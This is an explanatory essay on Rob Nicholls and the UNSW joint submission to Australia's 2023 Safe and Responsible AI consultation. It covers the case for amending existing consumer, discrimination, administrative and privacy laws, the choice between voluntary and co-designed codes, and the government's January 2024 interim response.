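# Rob Nicholls on Australia's 2023 Safe and Responsible AI consultation

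## The 2023 consultation and Rob Nicholls's part in it

*Safe and responsible AI in Australia* was a public consultation that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources held between 1 June and 4 August 2023. The department wanted to know whether the country's laws and voluntary schemes were adequate for artificial intelligence (AI), and what to add if they were not. Rob Nicholls, a specialist in competition and technology regulation, was then an associate professor at UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales). He responded jointly with his colleagues Lyria Bennett Moses, Katharine Kemp, Annabelle Lee and Kayleen Manwaring. They advised the government to amend existing laws instead of passing a general AI act, to prefer binding codes to those written by industry itself, and to look to Switzerland before the European Union. The government gave an interim response on 17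 January 2024.

### What the department asked, and why

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, opened the consultation by releasing two papers. In the discussion paper, the department described existing rules in Australia and abroad, looked for gaps and set out options. The National Science and Technology Council supplied a companion report on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic acknowledged that Australia already had some safeguards but thought it was time to ask whether they were fit for purpose.

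The consultation took place when it did largely because of ChatGPT. In *Responsible AI Australia have your say*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2023) pointed to the chatbot's impact over the previous six months and to the many countries already considering new arrangements. Australia's main instrument was a set of voluntary ethics principles from 2019, which officials had tested with companies such as Telstra and Microsoft. The department invited views on voluntary tools, enforceable rules, or a mixture of the two.

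The department also thought that, because Australia is a fairly small, open economy, rules out of step with those of its trading partners could affect its access to AI systems sold worldwide. The direction of the technology was uncertain too. *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation*, published by iTnews, quoted the companion report's view that it was "almost impossible to accurately forecast opportunities over the next decade".

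Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023), a law firm's summary of the discussion paper, lists all 20 questions. Question 1 concerned definitions. Questions 2 to 4 covered risks that existing law misses, measures short of regulation, and coordination across government, and question 5 covered foreign models. Questions 6 to 11 covered whether to target the public or the private sector and whether to use general or technology-specific solutions, as well as transparency, outright bans, and public trust. Questions 12 and 13 dealt with the effect of bans on trade and the technology sector, and with "conformity infrastructure", meaning the bodies and procedures that check products against standards. Questions 14 to 20 concerned a risk-based approach, under which duties grow with the harm that a use of AI could do.

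Readers interpreted the paper's scope differently. Cornwalls thought its concept of AI ranged from simple rules-based algorithms to neural networks, and noted that the department had also considered automated decisions that use no AI. Nicholls and his co-authors thought the formal definition left out expert systems, an older kind of AI that reasons from explicitly programmed rules.

The department attached a draft of the risk-based approach. North (2023), in *Calculated risk*, a law-firm commentary, traced it to the European Union's model and laid out its three levels:

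- low risk, where effects are limited, reversible or brief;
- medium risk, where they are ongoing and hard to reverse;
- high risk, where they are systemic, irreversible or perpetual.

The department gave two examples of high risk, surgical robots and the real-time decisions of self-driving cars. The same duties would apply at each risk level, but in different forms. An impact assessment, for instance, might be a basic self-assessment at the lowest level and an independent expert's assessment at the highest. The other draft duties included notifying people materially affected by a system, having a human approve some decisions, explaining results, training staff, and monitoring and documentation. North noticed one large difference from the European draft: the Australian one had no fourth level for uses dangerous enough to ban. The department asked the public about bans in a separate, open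 question.

In its own submission, Gradient Institute objected that the draft approach would not aim controls at the risks of a particular application, and that it ignored new dangers to public safety from the most capable general models.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources extended the deadline for submissions from 26 July to 4 August. It received more than 500 and had published 448 of them by November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2023). Individuals wrote over a fifth of the submissions, according to the department's *Australian Government's interim response*, and officials also heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables. Nothing in the process gave the joint submission special standing.

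### Nicholls's career

Nicholls came to the subject from engineering and telecommunications. He has a first degree in electronics and communications engineering from the University of Birmingham, and an MA and PhD from UNSW. He spent twelve years as a consultant at the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, part of that time as a partner, and also worked for the firm Webb Henderson and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national competition regulator. From 2012 to 2020 he was Australia's Independent Telecommunications Adjudicator. The Law Society of NSW's *Dr. Rob Nicholls* (2025) adds that he is an accredited mediator and has given expert evidence in the Federal Court.

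He was an associate professor in regulation and governance at the UNSW Business School. According to The Media Online's *Rob Nicholls*, he headed the school's Regulatory Laboratory (RegLab), a research group on regulators and the businesses they regulate, and was a deputy director of the university's cyber security institute. He has since moved to the University of Sydney. *Dr Rob Nicholls*, a guest page from the podcast Ruminants, lists him as a senior research associate at its Centre for AI, Trust and Governance.

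His publications follow the same path. The earliest listed in UNSW Allens Hub's *Associate Professor Rob Nicholls* date from 1999 and deal with internet connections and caching. Later ones cover radio spectrum, location data, competition between banks, and bargaining between news publishers and digital platforms. He writes about algorithms mostly in relation to competition law, as in a 2018 article with Brent Fisse on whether Australia's new law on concerted practices could reach coordination by algorithm. Somebody with this record would tend to see AI as another business activity that existing regulators must deal with, and the joint submission largely treats it that way. But he was one of five authors, and the others had their own reasons for the same view.

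### The joint submission as a document

UNSW Allens Hub's *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), the joint submission, is 15 pages long and bears the date 26 July 2023, the original deadline. Two groups stood behind it. One was RegLab. The other was the UNSW Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation, a partnership between the university's law faculty and the law firm Allens. Bennett Moses and Kemp directed the Hub, and Manwaring was a senior research fellow there. (The Hub no longer exists. Allens's sponsorship ended on 1 June 2024, and the two directors wound the Hub up with the UNSW Allens Hub's *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2024).)

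The five authors state that the text reflects their views as researchers and is "not an institutional position", so it does not represent the views of UNSW or Allens. UNSW's AI Institute, with which all five were affiliated, sent a separate submission, and they referred the department to it for some of the more technical issues.

They answered only questions 1 to 11, 19 and 20, explaining that they had kept to their collective expertise. Nearly half of the submission is about question 2, where they list gaps in consumer, discrimination, administrative and privacy law. They did not answer questions 12 to 18. This omission matters because those questions asked directly whether respondents supported a risk-based approach, the department's main idea, and also covered the approach's benefits, limits and draft elements. The five did discuss how such an approach might apply to large language models,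 the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and whether it should be mandatory, so it is reasonable to infer that they accepted it as a working assumption. They neither endorsed nor rejected the department's draft in the submission.

### The Google funding

The five disclose in the submission that the UNSW Business School and external partners ("primarily, Google") jointly funded RegLab, which Nicholls headed, and that the Commonwealth provided additional research funding. They give no amounts, so Google's share of the budget is unknown, and they do not connect Google's money to this submission or to Nicholls personally. The disclosure covers RegLab but not the Hub, where at least three of the five worked. The Commonwealth was both a funder of RegLab and the government the five were advising.

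Google develops AI systems and had a stake in the outcome, which is most relevant to the advice against a general AI law. According to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while academics and consumers were more likely to want new laws or a specific AI act. On this point, the five academics were closer to industry than to most other academics.

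The disclosed funding is a good reason to test the arguments carefully, but it is weak evidence that the money shaped them. Bennett Moses had published an article on the problems of regulating by technology in 2013, a decade before the consultation, and the five cite it for their argument. Other proposals in the submission would put tighter limits on a company like Google. The five wanted a stricter definition of consent to the use of personal data, a right for individuals to go to court over privacy without waiting for the regulator, and mandatory codes where industry had been writing its own.

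### The South Australian and New South Wales submissions

Two state parliaments were holding AI inquiries in the same months, and the group sent each a version of its text with much of the wording unchanged. Nicholls signed both, with the same four colleagues. The UNSW Allens Hub's notice of the July submission, *Submission to Industry re safe and responsible AI* (2023), now links to all three submissions.

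The first, UNSW Allens Hub's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), went to South Australia on 18 August 2023. It moved privacy to the front because South Australia had no privacy statute of its own. The federal Privacy Act covered Commonwealth agencies and, in general, businesses with a turnover of at least $3 million, so South Australians lacked the statutory protection that people in New South Wales and Victoria had when state agencies handled their data. The paper was also more direct about Europe than the July submission, which had listed the "advantages of the Swiss over the EU approach" among its main points without explaining what was wrong with the EU approach. The August paper argued that the EU's AI Act, then close to completion, had merits but made the mistake of defining a technology and regulating it.

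The version for the state committee leaves out the answer on large language models, although the list of main points still mentions "some suggested characteristics for a risk-based approach". It also leaves out two proposals about complaints. In July the five had wanted people to be able to complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman about the federal government's use of AI, and had wanted an ombuds (an independent complaints handler) with AI expertise for the private sector. A state committee has no authority over the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which would explain the first omission but not the second. The authors gave no reason for either.

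New South Wales received the longest version, 16 pages, on 20 October. The most telling change in UNSW Allens Hub's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) concerns the state's AI Assurance Framework, which its agencies use to assess the risks of their AI projects. In July the five had recommended that the federal government develop internal policies along the lines of that framework. In October they still called the framework a positive step, but they also described its faults. For example, it required agencies to consider whether a project used data on "religious individuals" or "sexually diverse individuals". They argued that agencies should instead ask whether a system collects information on anyone's religion or sexuality, since the fact that an identifiable person is a heterosexual atheist is sensitive information too. A footnote adds that the framework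 seemed to have reversed the relation between the size of a group and the risk.

The October text also has a section on intellectual property, which the July text did not cover. The authors thought that copying works to train a model was probably unlawful in Australia, while some other countries might allow it, and they saw a risk that rightsholders could use the narrower Australian exceptions to keep the technology from Australians. They asked for more openness about police use of facial recognition and predictive policing. They also supported a general ban on unfair trading practices, where in July they had only observed that without one the law failed to catch some manipulative website designs. Some of this reflects what the government had done since July. The federal Treasury had begun consulting on unfair trading in August, and in September the government had agreed to much of the privacy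 reform that the five had been asking for.

### What belongs to Nicholls alone

Nicholls put his name to the same core positions three times in under three months, so it is safe to say he supported them, but much less safe to say he originated any particular one. The signatures are in alphabetical order, and no section carries an author's name. The few clues point mostly to his colleagues. The argument about definitions relies on Bennett Moses's publications, the consumer law section draws heavily on Manwaring's, and the privacy section cites Kemp's. The five cite nothing by Nicholls.

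The answer on industry codes is the most likely part to be Nicholls's work, though this is a guess. In it, the authors recommend that regulators, industry and other groups draft binding rules together, and offer to act as facilitators. Nicholls is a mediator, and in 2022 he had published an article under his own name called *The rise of regulatory co-design and the law*. The shared theme doesn't prove that he wrote the answer. He had also been writing submissions with these colleagues for years, with Kemp since 2018 and with Bennett Moses since 2020, and people who write together that often may no longer know who first had which idea.

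No signed article or named quotation from June 2023 to early 2024 has been found in which Nicholls comments on the consultation itself. He did write about AI in that period. In his November 2023 article *Do you trust AI to write the news?*, he discussed the Guardian's complaint that Microsoft had damaged the newspaper's reputation by running a tasteless AI-generated poll beside one of its stories, and he warned that people would have to "wise up" to protect the integrity of the news media.

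## Why the joint submission preferred amending existing laws to a general AI law

The department's first question was only about definitions, but the five authors used their answer to argue against a general AI law for Australia. Most of their other recommendations depend on that argument.

### The argument about definitions

In their July submission for the UNSW Allens Hub, the five say that no single definition of AI suits every purpose, so they don't think the discussion paper's definition is wrong in itself. A university describing a course can define AI differently from a parliament writing a law. But a parliament that limits a law to AI assumes that the harms it cares about come from AI and little else. The five think this assumption fails for all the harms the department listed.

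The joint submission's main example is Robodebt. Under this scheme, the Australian government took people's annual income from tax records, averaged it across the fortnights of the year, and raised a welfare debt if the average didn't match what they had reported. The method was unlawful, and a royal commission reported on it in July 2023, the month of the submission. The calculation needed only a few explicit rules and no learning from data, so a law about machine learning would not have covered it. Yet the scheme produced wrong decisions on a huge scale, which is much of what people fear from AI.

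Bias also arises without AI. Organisations have long used ordinary statistics or stereotypes to justify decisions that disadvantage some groups. The five give other examples of problems that don't require AI. People faked photographs before deepfakes existed, and they write misinformation without AI. A badly programmed expert system can give false answers, just as ChatGPT can. Organisations often can't find out how the complex software they buy works, usually because the seller relies on trade secrets.

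They conclude that a law confined to "AI systems" would date as the technology changed and would also "fail to deal with problems we are already facing today". They would ask of each existing law whether it still achieves its purpose when people use AI, and amend it if it doesn't. (A Swiss position paper that they quote takes the same view.)

The joint submission accepts that it sometimes makes sense to define a technology and regulate it, and gives human cloning as an example. Australia banned particular techniques for producing human clones because people objected to those techniques, so the law had to define them. It could not sensibly ban the existence of human clones, since identical twins are clones.

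I think the weak step is the one about misinformation. The five concede that AI can speed up its production and help to target it, but set this aside because AI "is not a necessary ingredient". Cars are not a necessary ingredient of accidental death either, yet every country has road rules. A technology that makes an old harm much easier to cause may deserve its own rules. The argument does establish that an AI act could not replace repairs to other laws, but it leaves open whether such an act would be useful alongside them.

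### Consumer law

The five describe a gap in consumer law around manipulation that involves no lie. In what they call digital consumer manipulation, a business combines personal data with behavioural research to exploit a customer's biases, emotions or vulnerabilities for profit. One form is "margin optimisation" in insurance, where a firm adjusts the profit it seeks from each customer. A model can estimate how likely a customer is to shop around from the time they spend reading the terms or the websites they visited beforehand, and the firm can charge more to those who are less likely to do so. Another form is the "dark pattern", a website design that steers people into purchases or disclosures they don't want. Machine learning lets a business test such designs faster and tailor them to small groups.

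The Australian Consumer Law already prohibited misleading conduct, but some dark patterns mislead nobody. A cancellation process with nine screens can trap customers even if every screen is accurate. In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission had taken action against Amazon over its Prime subscription, under a statute that covers unfair as well as misleading conduct. Australia had no general prohibition on unfair trading, and the joint submission identified this as the gap.

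Parliament has since filled that gap by banning unfair trading practices. The bill passed on 2 July 2026 and the ban begins on 1 July 2027, according to Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026). Under the test described in Bright Law's *Unfair trading practices ban passed by Parliament* (2026), a business breaks the ban if, in connection with supplying a product or service, it manipulates a consumer in a way that harms them or probably will. This is the kind of law the five wanted, since the test applies equally to manipulation by a machine-learning system and by a salesperson. The ban may not cover margin optimisation, though. A court would have to decide whether charging someone more because a model predicts they won't shop around counts as manipulation.

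### Discrimination law

Legislators wrote Australia's discrimination laws with human prejudice in mind, and the joint submission argues that the laws are poorly suited to bad AI models. It gives a hypothetical hiring system as an example.

Suppose an employer trains a system on its past hires and, to be safe, deletes every applicant's sex from the data. The system learns to favour people who have never taken a long career break. One hundred men and one hundred women apply, and 80 of the men and 40 of the women have had no such break. The system shortlists half of the applicants without a break and a tenth of the rest, which gives 42 men and 26 women.

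A rejected woman could first claim direct discrimination, meaning that the employer treated her worse because of her sex. The employer would answer that the system had no data on her sex and would have given a man with the same career the same score. She could then claim indirect discrimination, because favouring unbroken careers disadvantages women. The employer could respond that the condition was reasonable in the circumstances and therefore not discriminatory. The five think that relying on a generally useful system "may well be 'reasonable'" even if it is biased. Deleting sex from the records also makes the bias harder to find, because an employer with no record of sex cannot count the 42 and the 26.

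The five proposed that the law set out what testing an organisation must do when it bases decisions about people on inferences from data. The employer in the example could keep applicants' sex in a separate file, compare the shortlisting rates, and run the system again without the information on career breaks. If the system still picked good staff almost as well, the employer would struggle to argue that the original version was reasonable. The same duty would apply to an employer using a spreadsheet. The five also suggested testing search engines and generative AI, so that people looking for pictures of professionals do not see only white men.

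The joint submission did not specify how large a difference would fail the test or who would check the results, and these would be the hardest parts to draft. The consumer and privacy reforms of 2024 to 2026 did not add such a testing duty to discrimination law.

### Administrative law

Many Australian statutes allow a computer to make an official's decisions. Section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act, for example, lets the departmental secretary arrange for computer programs to make any decision the secretary may make under the Act, and treats each program's output as the secretary's own decision. The five list 18 Commonwealth laws with similar wording, on subjects including migration, customs, social security and veterans' entitlements, and consider many of them particularly troubling after Robodebt.

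The five objected that these provisions grant the power with almost no conditions. Some provide for certificates that a system is "functioning correctly", but the phrase doesn't suit statistical models well. A model designed to be right 95% of the time is functioning correctly when it gets one person in twenty wrong. They wanted the law to distinguish a program that fails to meet its specification from one that meets it and still makes mistakes.

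Nicholls and his four co-authors proposed that laws treating a system's output as an official's decision should also require transparency, adequate testing, and explanations that match the reasons an official would have to give. They wanted to stop departments from signing contracts that keep crucial parts of such a system confidential. These duties would apply however simple the system was, so they would cover arithmetic like Robodebt's. The five also thought the case for an Australian Law Reform Commission review of the whole area had grown stronger.

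This area had changed the least by late 2026. The government promised rules for automated decisions after the royal commission, but Bello y Villarino and Fraser, in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, saw only "some hope" of them. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September. According to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep humans accountable. It would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements. The bill comes close to what the five requested, but it is not assured of passing because it comes from outside the government.

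One narrower measure did pass, as part of the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024. According to Wotton Kearney's *Australian Privacy Act Reforms* (2026), organisations must be transparent about automated decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests. From December 2026, they must disclose their use of such systems in a privacy policy. The five submitters had already said in 2023 that notice alone was inadequate.

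### Privacy law

Nicholls and his four co-authors asked for six amendments to the federal Privacy Act. The 2024 Act included none of them and instead created a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy. Several of the six appeared in a draft bill that the government released on 31 August 2026.

| What the five asked for in 2023 | In the 2026 draft? |
|---|---|
| A clearer and wider definition of personal information | Yes |
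| A "fair and reasonable" test for handling it, in addition to consent | Yes |
| Coverage of small businesses | No |
| Consent that is voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous | Yes |
| A direct right to take a privacy complaint to court | No |
| Privacy impact assessments before high-risk activities | Not among the measures Nicholls described |

The two clear omissions come from A&O Shearman's *New rules of engagement* (2026).

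Some of these amendments relate specifically to AI. The five thought a better definition of personal information would push organisations to guard against model inversion attacks, which use a trained model's outputs to reconstruct the data behind it, and membership inference attacks, which work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. The fair and reasonable test matters because few people can understand what a company will do with their data, so their consent is weak protection. The five also wanted the law to disregard consent to extra uses of data, including AI-related ones, if a company made that consent a condition of supplying a product.

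The draft test could conflict with the submission's proposal on discrimination. One factor in the test is whether an organisation could achieve its purpose with less data, but an employer testing for bias needs to hold more. The law could treat bias testing as a legitimate purpose, but the wording would have to make that explicit.

Nicholls discussed the draft under his own name in IDM's *Australia is eyeing a world‑first ‘fair and reasonable’ test for data collection* (2026), republished from The Conversation. He called the test the centrepiece of the bill and liked that businesses "cannot consent their way around it". In his view, it moves the burden of protecting privacy from individuals to organisations. He noted that inferences drawn by AI would count as collected information. He regretted that the Privacy Act would still generally not let individuals take legal action themselves, although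 the 2023 review had recommended giving them that right.

In the article, Nicholls treats AI and smart glasses as things that a good privacy law should cover, which fits the joint submission's preference for amending existing laws. The article does not address whether Australia needs a general AI act, and no signed statement by him for or against one has been found.

The government hoped to legislate by December 2026, according to Thomsons' *A further stage of privacy reform* (2026). Comments closed on 18 September, and in October JWS's *Digital Bytes* (2026) still described the bill as an exposure draft.

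### Where the five accepted rules about AI

The submission makes several exceptions to its preference for general laws. It accepts technology-specific rules for using biometrics (such as faces and fingerprints) to identify people en masse, and for weapons that can kill without a human decision. It would also ban or strongly restrict AI as the main decision-maker in a process that needs careful human judgement, where it might cause significant harm or burden human rights. Its examples are lethal force by police or the military and formal dispute resolution, which it would leave to human judges and juries.

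Mass biometric identification fits their theory easily because, as with cloning, a law can name the practice without defining AI. Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023), in *Discussion Paper, ‘Safe and responsible AI in Australia’*, describe a model law on facial recognition that takes this approach. It would require anyone developing or deploying such a system to assess its risks, and would prohibit high-risk uses apart from listed exceptions, such as some law enforcement and genuine academic research.

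The bans fit less well as written. If a court let a simple rules-based program decide cases, litigants would lose their human judge just as they would with a neural network, but a ban on "AI" might not apply. The submission's reasoning about Robodebt suggests it would be better to require that a human decide, which would also work for lethal force. The criterion for a ban also seems broader than intended. Refusing a visa can do serious harm and can require careful judgement, yet the submission lists the Migration Act among the statutes that need better safeguards and does not propose ending automated decisions under it.

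The five also proposed a private-sector ombuds with expertise in AI. If this office could hear only complaints about AI, a company would first argue that its software wasn't AI, and the office would need the definition that the five wanted to avoid. The problem would mostly disappear if the office could hear complaints about any automated decision, or if an existing ombuds hired AI experts. The five don't specify which they mean. They favoured a flexible label for coordination within government, and suggested "emerging technologies" in the South Australian version for the UNSW Allens Hub.

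The joint submission also proposed telling people when they are dealing with a machine and labelling AI-generated images. The labelling proposal is harder to reconcile with the claim that there is "no need to define" AI, because a labelling rule has to separate an AI-generated image from a photograph that someone has retouched with ordinary software. That claim is therefore too strong, but a narrower one still holds, that different rules may need different definitions and Australia should not base all its duties on one.

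### The case for an AI act

Davis, Farthing and Santow, writing for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, called for an Australian AI act, but they agreed with the joint submission that law should be technology-neutral by default. The joint submission cites a 2020 article that Santow wrote with Bennett Moses on the right to reasons for decisions. In an article for the university, the three argued that existing law already applies to AI. They gave the example of secret commissions on health insurance, which are illegal whether the adviser uses an abacus or the most sophisticated software. They thought much of the problem was that nobody enforced such laws consistently.

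The joint submission proposed an act that would amend other laws rather than contain every duty relating to AI. The act would also define terms, such as what counts as "reasons" when AI informs a decision, and create an independent AI Commissioner to advise regulators, government and business. Under the act, the minister could make rules for an assurance framework, a set of checks that companies would carry out on their AI systems. Ministers can update such rules faster than parliament can amend an act, which partly addresses the concern that definitions become outdated.

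The Australian Academy of Science's *Is Australian science ready for AI?* (2025) supports a new act for the whole economy rather than changes within each field of law. The Academy took the same position when the government consulted on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, because a new act would provide consistency. It also thought an independent AI regulator would help define the differences between sectors.

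The joint submission has a good reply to the Academy, because a law that treats AI systems consistently can give unequal protection to people who suffer the same harm. Under a whole-economy AI act, the woman in the hiring example might have better protection if a neural network rejected her than if a spreadsheet did. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, also wanted existing rules applied flexibly to AI, though it said regulators would need the resources and skills to do this.

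The reply is much weaker against the Human Technology Institute's version, because a commissioner who gives advice can work with a loose definition of AI. The five wanted more expertise in regulators and better coordination across government, and they accepted that guidance and subordinate rules could explain how general laws apply to a particular technology. An act like the institute's could therefore have delivered several of their own proposals.

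Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues (2023), in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, raise a difficulty for anyone who relies on existing law. They agree that rules should usually target activities and outcomes, but they also want duties that apply while developers are designing a system, before it can hurt anyone. The five include some measures of this type, such as privacy impact assessments and tests for bias, but each deals with a harm that existing law already recognises. None of the four bodies of law the five would amend obviously covers a general model that helps someone carry out a serious attack, which is the sort of public safety danger Gradient Institute had in mind. The five endorsed the UNSW AI Institute's call for special consideration where safety is at stake, but they didn't say what law should provide it.

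Amending many laws is also slow. More than three years after the submission, parliament had passed the consumer reform, but the main privacy bill was still a draft and the promised rules on government decisions had not arrived. Bello y Villarino and Fraser complained of "so many stalled and part-completed regulatory processes". In the meantime, people harmed by automated decisions have had to rely largely on laws the five considered inadequate in 2023. An AI act would have had to pass through the same parliament, so the delay doesn't prove that the five chose the wrong route.

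## Voluntary codes, mandatory codes and the government's January 2024 response

General laws leave many details open, such as how an employer should test a hiring system for bias, and governments often rely on industry codes to settle them. In question 20, the department asked whether a risk-based approach to AI should be voluntary, self-regulated or mandatory, and whether it should cover public or private organisations, and developers or deployers. In their submission for the UNSW Allens Hub, the five authors advised against codes that industry writes for itself. They preferred binding codes that regulators, companies and other affected groups would draft together.

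### The misinformation code

The five based this advice on Australia's recent experience with online misinformation. They thought self-regulation there had suffered from long delays and from "information asymmetries", meaning that companies knew much more than regulators did. They gave no details, but Reset.Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023), a submission from a policy advocacy group, supplies some. The misinformation code was voluntary, so a company that didn't want to improve could stay out. Eight companies had signed: Adobe, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Redbubble, TikTok and Twitter. Telegram and BitChute had not, although both were known channels for misinformation.

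The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the regulator, also lacked the power to oversee the companies that did sign. A platform can see how far a false post spread before its staff removed it, while an outsider may know only what the platform chooses to publish. In 2023 the government planned to give ACMA powers over information gathering and record keeping, and to let it write its own standards as a fallback. AI developers have a similar advantage over regulators because they know the results of model tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

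Governments often compromise by letting industry write a voluntary code that becomes mandatory if companies breach it. The five pointed out that a regulator must then watch for breaches. It would need staff and access to company information from the first day, so the government would save little by keeping the code voluntary at first.

### Whether co-design would work better

Reset.Tech Australia objected to co-regulation as well as to voluntary codes, and wanted regulators to write the rules. Its main example was the Online Safety Act, under which industry drafts a code and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, accepts or rejects it. The Commissioner found that the first drafts did not protect the community adequately and sent them back. She accepted six of the revised drafts, permanently rejected two and began writing replacements. Reset.Tech thought the industry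 drafts fell below both existing safety norms and international best practice, and that the repeated drafting and review took a lot of time without preventing any harm.

Online safety codes become mandatory once the Commissioner registers them, so making a code binding does not in itself make it strict. Industry writes the first draft of these codes, and a regulator who can only accept or reject it will be tempted to pass a mediocre code because the alternative is another year without one. Under the co-design the five proposed, the regulator and consumer groups would take part in drafting from the start. Companies arguing that a rule was unworkable would also have to explain why, which is how the five expected co-design to reduce the information gap.

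That answers only part of the objection. Companies could still choose what to reveal, and they could afford to send more people to more meetings than a charity could. Reset.Tech complained that the online safety process had already burdened civil society with frequent requests to take part. The five did recommend public money to help consumer groups and privacy advocates attend meetings on technical standards, and the same help would make sense here. But they didn't say who would decide if the participants disagreed, or what would happen if the talks dragged on. Co-design would probably need the two powers the government was planning for ACMA: to demand information, and to write the rules if industry stalled.

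The five also claimed that involving a variety of groups would make the codes apply to all the organisations the department had asked about. This doesn't follow, because helping to draft a code doesn't bind anyone to it. Parliament would have to specify whom the code covered, including foreign developers who had taken no part in drafting it.

Public opinion favours a strong role for the regulator. In a December 2022 poll of 1,502 adults that Reset.Tech cites, only 21% trusted the social media industry to write its own codes. In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of comments on the government's 2024 proposals, management professor Nicole Gillespie reported that Australians also preferred that government or an independent regulator, rather than industry, regulate AI.

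### Industry's case for voluntary rules

Industry's case is mostly about cost and flexibility. AIIA (2024), an Australian technology industry body, was concerned that some businesses lack the resources to comply fully with complex regulation, and that new duties might discourage the use of AI to defend computer networks. ITIF, a US technology think tank, urged the government in its *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) to set objectives for each sector first and to act on evidence instead of public fear. Alex Jenkins, a data science specialist quoted by Scimex, thought that voluntary guidelines could give Australian start-ups the freedom to experiment, but that they left consumers with too little protection.

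The argument about cost is persuasive for a small firm that uses AI to sort its invoices, but much less so for a large developer or a hospital using AI in diagnosis. A risk-based law can exempt the small firm without exempting the others. Writing codes is expensive too, and Reset.Tech noted that smaller companies end up relying on large international platforms to lead the process. According to the Australian Government, submissions in 2023 broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough where a system could do harm, but disagreed over what kind of law should replace them.

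### Binding the government first

The five wanted the Commonwealth to bind itself, starting with procurement, before it had settled all the rules for business. Procurement rules would require departments to consider fairness and accountability when choosing an AI system, and would preserve their right to disclose important information about how it worked. The five expected such rules to have far more effect than ethics principles, because a supplier can lose a contract for ignoring them, while an organisation that ignores a principle faces little consequence.

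They also proposed that the Commonwealth become a "model user" of AI. The idea comes from the Commonwealth's existing duty to be a "model litigant", which requires government bodies to behave honestly and fairly in legal disputes. That duty rests on section 55ZF of the Judiciary Act, which lets the Attorney-General issue directions about the Commonwealth's legal work. The five suggested creating the model user duty by amending the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, which governs how Commonwealth bodies are run. They did not draft the duty, so it is unclear how much it would add to the testing and transparency they wanted in administrative law.

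People could complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman if a department broke the duty, once the government had carried out recommendations 21.1 to 21.5 of the Robodebt royal commission. The Ombudsman can investigate and recommend changes but cannot overturn a decision, so it would be better suited to a complaint about poor testing than to one from somebody whose payment had stopped.

The five thought different rules for government and business were often justified. Officials must give reasons for most decisions, but in the five's example, a dating site that promised to "meet your mystery dream match" could succeed or fail in the market without explaining its choices. Reset.Tech wanted equal transparency in both sectors, partly because private companies do so much government work. The five's procurement rules would cover those contractors, but not an insurer or a landlord whose secret model could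 do as much harm as a government department's.

As of March 2026, state and federal governments had at least 21 mandatory or nearly mandatory policies on their own use of AI, according to Bello y Villarino and Fraser, who thought the results on transparency so far "have not been great".

### Fine-tuning a model in a government department

In question 19, the department asked how a risk-based approach might apply to general-purpose systems such as large language models. The submission's answer is short and abstract, so an invented case may help. Suppose a government department wants a language model to draft replies to people who ask about a payment for carers. It plans to fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset of thousands of old letters and officials' replies.

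The department would first choose a model using the candidates' model cards, which the five wanted suppliers to provide as a condition of selling generative AI to government. A card lists the model's name, version and type, its inputs and outputs, its training data, its test results, and its known limitations and biases. The department might reject a model whose card shows that it often misunderstands people who write imperfect English, even if it does better than the others on average, because many carers learned English as adults.

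Staff next have to examine the tuning data directly, because the letters have no model card. They might find that replies written before a change in the law give the wrong income limit, or that officials wrote curt answers to people with poor spelling. A model trained on those replies would learn to do the same, so the department would correct or remove them before training.

The five then wanted the department to analyse the "weights and biases" of the tuned model in light of its intended use, and to repeat the analysis whenever it changed the model. The phrase is ambiguous, because in machine learning weights and biases are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, while in ordinary English a bias is a prejudice. Staff couldn't learn much by reading those numbers. They could look for prejudice by sending the model pairs of letters that differed only in the writer's name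 or spelling, and comparing the replies.

Finally, the five suggested that the law could require public bodies to publish an accurate model card for any model they had fine-tuned, along with the tuning data, weights and biases. Researchers could then check the department's claims for themselves, but the letters in the tuning data would describe people's illnesses, incomes and families. Even with the name removed, a letter about a rare disease in a small town may identify its writer.

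Publishing the weights carries risks even if the department keeps the letters secret. Anyone with the weights could run the model inversion and membership inference attacks that the five had warned about, on their own computer and as often as they liked. Merely learning that someone's letter was in the tuning data would reveal that they had asked about a carer's payment. An attacker could also search in private for wording that made the model give a false or unsafe answer, then use it on the live service. A supplier might refuse to release the weights of a commercial model.

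Erica Mealy, a computer scientist quoted by Scimex, thought transparency and privacy were "competing interests at best", and that training data could not be both private and open to the public. This is true of the raw letters, but a department could publish the model card and test results, and let the Ombudsman or an independent auditor inspect the letters and weights. The five's answer on transparency supports this compromise, because they wrote that the crucial questions were what to disclose, to whom, how and in which contexts.

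### The interim response

In its interim response of 17 January 2024, the Australian Government agreed that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent harm from AI. It chose three immediate measures. The National AI Centre would work with industry on a voluntary AI Safety Standard, because businesses had found the many existing principles and frameworks hard to navigate. The department would discuss voluntary labelling and watermarking of AI-generated material with industry. A temporary expert group would help develop options for mandatory guardrails.

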